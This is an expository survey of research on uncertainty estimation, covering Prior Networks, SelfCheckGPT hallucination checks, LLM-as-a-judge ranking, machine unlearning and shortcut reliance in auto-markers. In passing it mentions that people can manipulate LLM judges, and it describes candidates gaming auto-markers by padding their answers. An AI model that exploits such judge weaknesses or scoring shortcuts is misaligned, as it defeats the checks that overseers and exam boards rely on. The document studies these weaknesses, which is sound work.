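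Prior Networks still classified less accurately than real ensembles. Distillation, an older technique, trains one network to copy an ensemble's average prediction, which keeps most of the accuracy but loses the disagreement among the members. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) trained a Prior Network on each member's separate predictions. If two members output (1, 0) and (0, 1), ordinary distillation passes on only the average, (0.5, 0.5), whereas their method passes on both predictions. Their network came close to the ensemble's accuracy and detected errors and out-of-distribution inputs better than a network trained by ordinary distillation.

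### Objections to Prior Networks

The most obvious objection to the original training method is that it needs examples of inputs that nobody can list in advance. Malinin and Gales acknowledged in 2018 that the true out-of-distribution data are unknown, and they used either artificial examples or another dataset instead. CIFAR-100 can conveniently supply unfamiliar images for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but an exam board has no equivalent collection of every accent missing from its auto-marker's training data. Distribution distillation avoids this problem because it can use the original training inputs alone and take its measure of disagreement from the ensemble.

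A deeper objection concerns what the uncertainty values mean. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a Prior Network learns under ideal reverse-KL training. If the true probabilities of two classes are (p, 1 − p), the network's best output is

(1 + νp, 1 + ν(1 − p)),

where ν is a number that the developer chooses before training. For a toss-up with ν at 100, the result is (51, 51), and knowledge uncertainty is 0.007 bits. With ν at 10 it is (6, 6), and knowledge uncertainty is 0.058 bits, about eight times as much. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula, although knowledge uncertainty should shrink towards zero as data accumulate. Shen and colleagues also trained Prior Networks and related models on datasets of increasing size. Accuracy rose, but the measured knowledge uncertainty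 hardly changed. They concluded that these models are really detectors of out-of-distribution inputs.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) also answered no to the question in their title, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They noted, however, that detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires only relative uncertainty values. An exam board also needs only relative values if it sends examiners the tenth of candidates whose marks are most uncertain. A fixed cut-off would be harder to use, because 0.05 bits could mean different things in two networks trained with different settings.

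Malinin and Gales partly anticipated the criticism in their 2018 paper. They distinguished uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs from uncertainty about the network's own parameters, and set the second aside by assuming there would be enough training data. More data of the familiar kind need not reduce uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. This defence is weaker for their later papers, which use "knowledge uncertainty" more broadly. In 2019, Malinin and colleagues included in their definition familiar regions with few training examples, where more data clearly should reduce the uncertainty.

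Distribution distillation is a better answer because its uncertainty comes from models whose predictions actually differ. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, it outperformed the original Prior Networks and similar methods at detecting both out-of-distribution images and classification errors, especially on CIFAR-100. They recommend this general approach and propose their own version, which trains each member of the ensemble on a different random part of the data. The drawback is that developers must train an ensemble first.

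### Sequences of words

A translation system or speech recogniser chooses a whole sequence of words, and there are too many possible sequences to compute the entropy formula exactly. A vocabulary of 40,000 units allows about 10⁹² sequences of length 20. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, approximated the sums in the formula with the few likely sequences that the system already considers when searching for its answer. They weighted each sequence by its probability and divided by its length, so that long sentences would not seem more uncertain just because they contain more words.

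They also introduced reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement within an ensemble. It is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's combined prediction to each member's prediction. The usual measure requires separate samples from every member, but this one needs only sequences from the combined prediction, so it adds almost no computation.

Malinin and Gales tested ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognisers. Total uncertainty was the best guide to errors. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 100 is perfect, it scored 65.9 for clear audiobook recordings, 71.7 for more difficult ones, and 45.8 for English-to-German translation. The translation score is probably too low, because the test compared each output with one reference translation and so penalised good translations that used different words.

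Measures of knowledge uncertainty helped detect out-of-distribution inputs. When Malinin and Gales gave the English-to-German models text that was already in German, the models copied it into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for the German text than for normal English input, and its detection score was at most 40.8, worse than guessing. Reverse mutual information, a measure of knowledge uncertainty, scored up to 89.2. The speech recognisers did not have this problem, and all but one of the measures detected French speech almost perfectly. Malinin and Gales suggested that sound gives a recogniser more information than text gives a translator, including the speaker's voice and the recording conditions.

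Running ten large models for each sentence takes a lot of computation, and distilling them proved harder for text than for images. In *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020), distribution distillation performed poorly on its own, but using one distilled network for the corrections and another for the uncertainty worked. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) traced part of the difficulty to the number of classes. With thousands of possible outputs, training concentrated on the tiny probabilities of unlikely ones. They replaced the members' predictions with a single Dirichlet target derived from the ensemble and used reverse-KL training, which worked with 1,000 image classes and with a translation vocabulary of 40,000. SelfCheckGPT, which Gales co-developed later, needs no ensemble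 because it compares repeated answers from one language model.

Most research on uncertainty still relied on small image collections such as CIFAR-10, where researchers created unfamiliar inputs by mixing datasets. Malinin, Gales and colleagues from several institutions released a more realistic test, *Shifts* (2021), which covers weather prediction, machine translation and the movement of vehicles near self-driving cars. Its data came from industrial sources and services, and the differences between the training and test data arose in real use.

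## Checking what large language models say, 2022 to 2026

The ensemble methods that Gales published in 2020 need several models and the probability of every word. Users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had neither. They could only read its replies, which might contain hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed *SelfCheckGPT*, a check that uses only the text. It gives the model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measures whether the answers agree. A model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, whereas details it invents tend to change between answers.

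### SelfCheckGPT

The software splits the first answer into sentences and collects N further answers to the same prompt. In the most accurate version, it then asks a language model whether each further answer supports a given sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for sentence i is the average,

S(i) = (1/N) × Σ x(i, n),

where x(i, n) is the value for that sentence and further answer n. Suppose the first answer gives Leeds as a chemist's birthplace. Of five further answers, two support this and three name other towns. The score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 means that every answer supports the sentence and 1 means that none does.

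The other four versions each replace the yes-no prompt with a different comparison. One uses a smaller network trained to recognise when one text contradicts another. Another generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the further answers lead to the same choices. A third finds the most similar sentence in each further answer. The simplest only counts words, and flags a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that is rare in the further answers.

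To test them, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these, 27.0 per cent were accurate, 33.1 per cent contained some false information and 39.9 per cent were entirely invented. They also had GPT-3 generate 20 more answers for each passage.

The first two columns of results in the table measure how well each method ranks the sentences it is looking for above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of such sentences in the data. The last column gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between each method's scores and human judgements of whole passages.

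| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average word probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Most similar sentence | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Contradiction network | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Yes-no prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

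The yes-no prompt's score of 93.4 for finding false sentences is less impressive given that guessing scores 73.0. Finding accurate sentences is harder, and on that task the prompt scored 67.1, compared with 27.0 for guessing. The prompt also did better than GPT-3's own word probabilities, which ChatGPT's users could not see.

The prompt method requires a lot of computation. A passage had about eight sentences, so comparing each with 20 further answers took about 160 prompts. With four further answers, the correlation for passages fell only slightly, to 76.5. Manakul and colleagues suggested that the contradiction network might be the most practical choice, since it is nearly as accurate as the prompt and needs much less computation.

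### Errors that a model repeats

The main weakness of SelfCheckGPT is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If the chemist was born in York but all five further answers also name Leeds, the score is 0, as it would be for a true statement. Ensembles have the same problem when all the members agree on a wrong answer.

In one of the 2023 experiments, Manakul and colleagues replaced the further answers with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation for passages rose from 78.3 to 85.9, which suggests how much checking against outside evidence can add. Repeated errors probably account for some of the difference, though the experiment did not isolate them.

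Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They put factual questions to two fairly small models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and reworded each question up to 30 times. Some wrong answers could be corrected by rewording the question, while others persisted under every wording. They then evaluated 14 published methods. The seven that estimate uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT, missed on average 34.2 per cent of the persistent errors and 35.6 per cent of the correctable ones.

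That result for persistent errors is better than the Leeds example would suggest. A model can be wrong under every wording and still name a different town each time, which a consistency check can detect. The methods did worse on errors that the models repeated even when the prompt allowed them to answer "I don't know". On average, the seven methods missed half of these errors, which made up only 4 per cent of the wrong answers. The miss rate varied widely between methods, so SelfCheckGPT's may be quite different.

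Newer methods have also overtaken SelfCheckGPT in general accuracy. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. On three sets of open questions, they measured how often each method gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one. The contradiction-network version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 78.3%, the highest of the 11 methods that compare repeated answers, but the runner-up scored 78.2%.

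Asking the model once how confident it was scored between 69.8 and 77.1, depending on the form of the question. Asking five times and averaging raised the score to between 79.0 and 82.5. The best version asks for several possible answers, with a probability for each and one for "none of the above". Comparing answers is therefore still useful, but it works better when combined with the model's stated confidence. However, in tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that relied on stated confidence were the worst at detecting persistent errors. Methods that read the network's internal activity were the best, but users of a commercial chatbot usually have no access to that activity.

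### Language models as judges

SelfCheckGPT's yes-no prompt uses a language model to judge a text. LLM-as-a-judge extends this to the quality of summaries or stories, where there is no single right answer. Liusie, Manakul and Gales found that medium-sized models agree better with people when comparing two texts than when giving each text a mark. But comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 comparisons for 16 texts and more than 1.1 million for 1,056.

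Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, showed how to rank the texts with far fewer. They adapted the Bradley-Terry model, which can rank sports players from match results. It gives each text a score s, and the probability that text A beats text B is

σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The ordinary version uses only wins and losses. A language model also supplies a probability p that A is better, so a narrow preference can count for less than a strong one. Each comparison contributes the factor

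σ(s_A − s_B)^p × (1 − σ(s_A − s_B))^(1 − p),

and the software looks for the scores that make the product of all the factors as large as possible. One factor on its own is largest when σ equals p. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.73 against B, the best gap between their scores is therefore about 1. If it also gives B a probability of 0.73 against C, then A is about 2 ahead of C. The formula puts A's chance of beating C at 0.88, although the judge never compared them.

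Liusie and colleagues tested this on 100 articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. The table gives the correlation between the automatic and human rankings, multiplied by 100. The simplest method ranks the summaries by the share of comparisons they win.

| Judge | Share of wins, 48 comparisons | Adapted Bradley-Terry, 48 comparisons | Adapted Bradley-Terry, all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.6 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
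| Llama2-13B | 30.8 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 33.2 | 37.7 |
| FlanT5-3B | 34.1 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| FlanT5-11B | 31.2 | 38.5 | 40.5 |

For four of the five judges, using a fifth of the comparisons gave results within about 2 points of those from the full set, but even the best correlation in the table is only moderate. Judges can also favour a text because of its position in the prompt. Llama2-7B gave one position an average probability of 0.78, where an unbiased judge would give 0.5. Asking in both orders and averaging removes this bias but doubles the work, so Liusie and colleagues also built a correction into the formula, similar to an allowance for home advantage in football.

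They had chosen most of their comparisons at random. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, looked for a better way to choose the next pair. They approximated the uncertainty in the scores with a Gaussian and calculated the probability that the current order of two texts is wrong:

P(wrong order) = Φ(−gap / standard deviation of the gap),

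where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The second gap is more uncertain, but the probability of a wrong order is only 0.16, against 0.42 for the first pair. The judge should therefore compare the first pair next.

When FlanT5-3B judged the coherence of summaries, this rule needed 28 of the 240 comparisons to reach 90 per cent of the full set's performance, while an earlier rule needed about 83. For relevance, the number fell from 61 to 22.

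Fathullah and Gales were less successful at predicting which complete rankings were reliable. They tried to separate the better half of the rankings from the worse half, a task on which guessing scores 50. Most of their models scored about 65 with FlanT5-3B as the judge. Qwen2.5-3B ranked the summaries more accurately, but its uncertainty estimates were worse, scoring 61. They attributed part of the problem to overconfidence in modern language models, which a standard correction did not fix.

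Judges also differ in reliability, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) extends the adapted Bradley-Terry model to panels of language models. The method learns each judge's reliability and the ranking together from the comparisons alone, without human labels. Gales's group also found that people can manipulate LLM judges.

### Removing knowledge from a model

A language model may also have learned facts that it should not repeat, such as personal details that privacy law protects. Retraining it without them takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train the finished model a little further until it stops giving the right answers. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025), with Gales as last author, investigated whether such methods remove a fact or only hide it among false ones. Guangzhi Sun was a junior research fellow at Trinity College, Cambridge, and Manakul had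 moved to the company SCB 10X.

WHP+, an existing method for making a model forget a person, trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by that person's name. The model then gives false answers without expressing uncertainty. One model trained this way gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Florentine historian.

Sun and colleagues proposed raising the model's uncertainty instead. Their software generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers about other people close to the original ones. They tested both methods on ten people with Wikipedia articles, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

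| Measure | Original model | WHP+ | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on open questions | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Correct on five-option questions about the ten people | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Correct on related questions it should still answer | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

Guessing among five options would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the WHP+ model could still often pick the fact from a list. It also answered "yes" to every yes-no question about the ten people, whether the statement was true or false.

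The evidence that the new method removes knowledge completely is weaker. Sun and colleagues adjusted the training until the model refused to answer, which partly explains the high refusal rate. When the prompt forced a "yes" or "no", the model said "yes" to 78 per cent of the true statements and to 58 and 66 per cent of two sets of false ones. Some information may remain, although there were only 23 true statements and, as Sun and colleagues point out, a name alone can suggest a nationality. The new method also damaged answers to the related questions in the last row more than WHP+ did.

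### Shortcuts in auto-markers

Candidates could have gamed a fully automatic version of the 2015 auto-marker. Newer auto-markers take the whole recording or transcript as input, but they can still rely on a shortcut, an easily measured feature that affects the model's score more than a human examiner's. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) describes an extreme case from an older test of essay marking, in which an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times got the highest possible score from the software and the lowest from a human reader.

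Longer answers often deserve higher marks, because fluent speakers tend to say more. Gao and colleagues therefore compared how strongly length correlates with the auto-marker's scores and with the examiners' scores. If the correlation is much higher for the auto-marker, the auto-marker is using length as a shortcut.

Gao and colleagues used recordings from the Speak & Improve practice site. The examiners' scores had a correlation of 0.66 with word count. Scores from an auto-marker that reads transcripts correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than with the examiners' scores (0.76). Scores from an auto-marker that works from audio had a correlation of 0.71 with speaking time, compared with 0.45 for the examiners' scores. Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model not trained on this task, matched the examiners about as well as the transcript marker did, but its scores had a correlation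 of only 0.73 with word count. They suggest that the model had no opportunity to learn the shortcuts in the training data.

The usual remedies need length to be a separate input that the developer can reduce or remove. These networks receive no such input and pick up length indirectly from the transcript or sound. Gao and colleagues therefore put a penalty on the scores themselves, and trained the network to minimise

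L = −ρ(predicted scores, examiners' scores) + λ × ρ(predicted scores, length).

Here ρ is the rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and so works for quantities on different scales. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.13, reducing the transcript marker's correlation with length from 0.87 to 0.66 lowers the penalty by about 0.03, so training favours that change as long as the correlation with the examiners' scores falls by less than that.

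Gao and colleagues describe two ways to set λ. In human-alignment mode, the auto-marker depends on length about as much as the examiners do. This took a λ of about 0.13 for the transcript marker, which remained competitive in accuracy, and about 0.17 for the sound marker, which lost a moderate amount of accuracy. Malpractice-suppression mode uses a larger λ to make padding even less rewarding, but it reduces accuracy more sharply and could be unfair to honest candidates who speak at length because they are fluent.

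The penalty was fairly selective. The auto-markers had not over-used the speech recogniser's confidence, and their correlation with it hardly changed until λ became large. But Gao and colleagues measured correlations on ordinary practice recordings and did not test candidates who deliberately padded their answers. A developer must also name each shortcut before training, so the penalty offers little protection against tricks nobody has anticipated.
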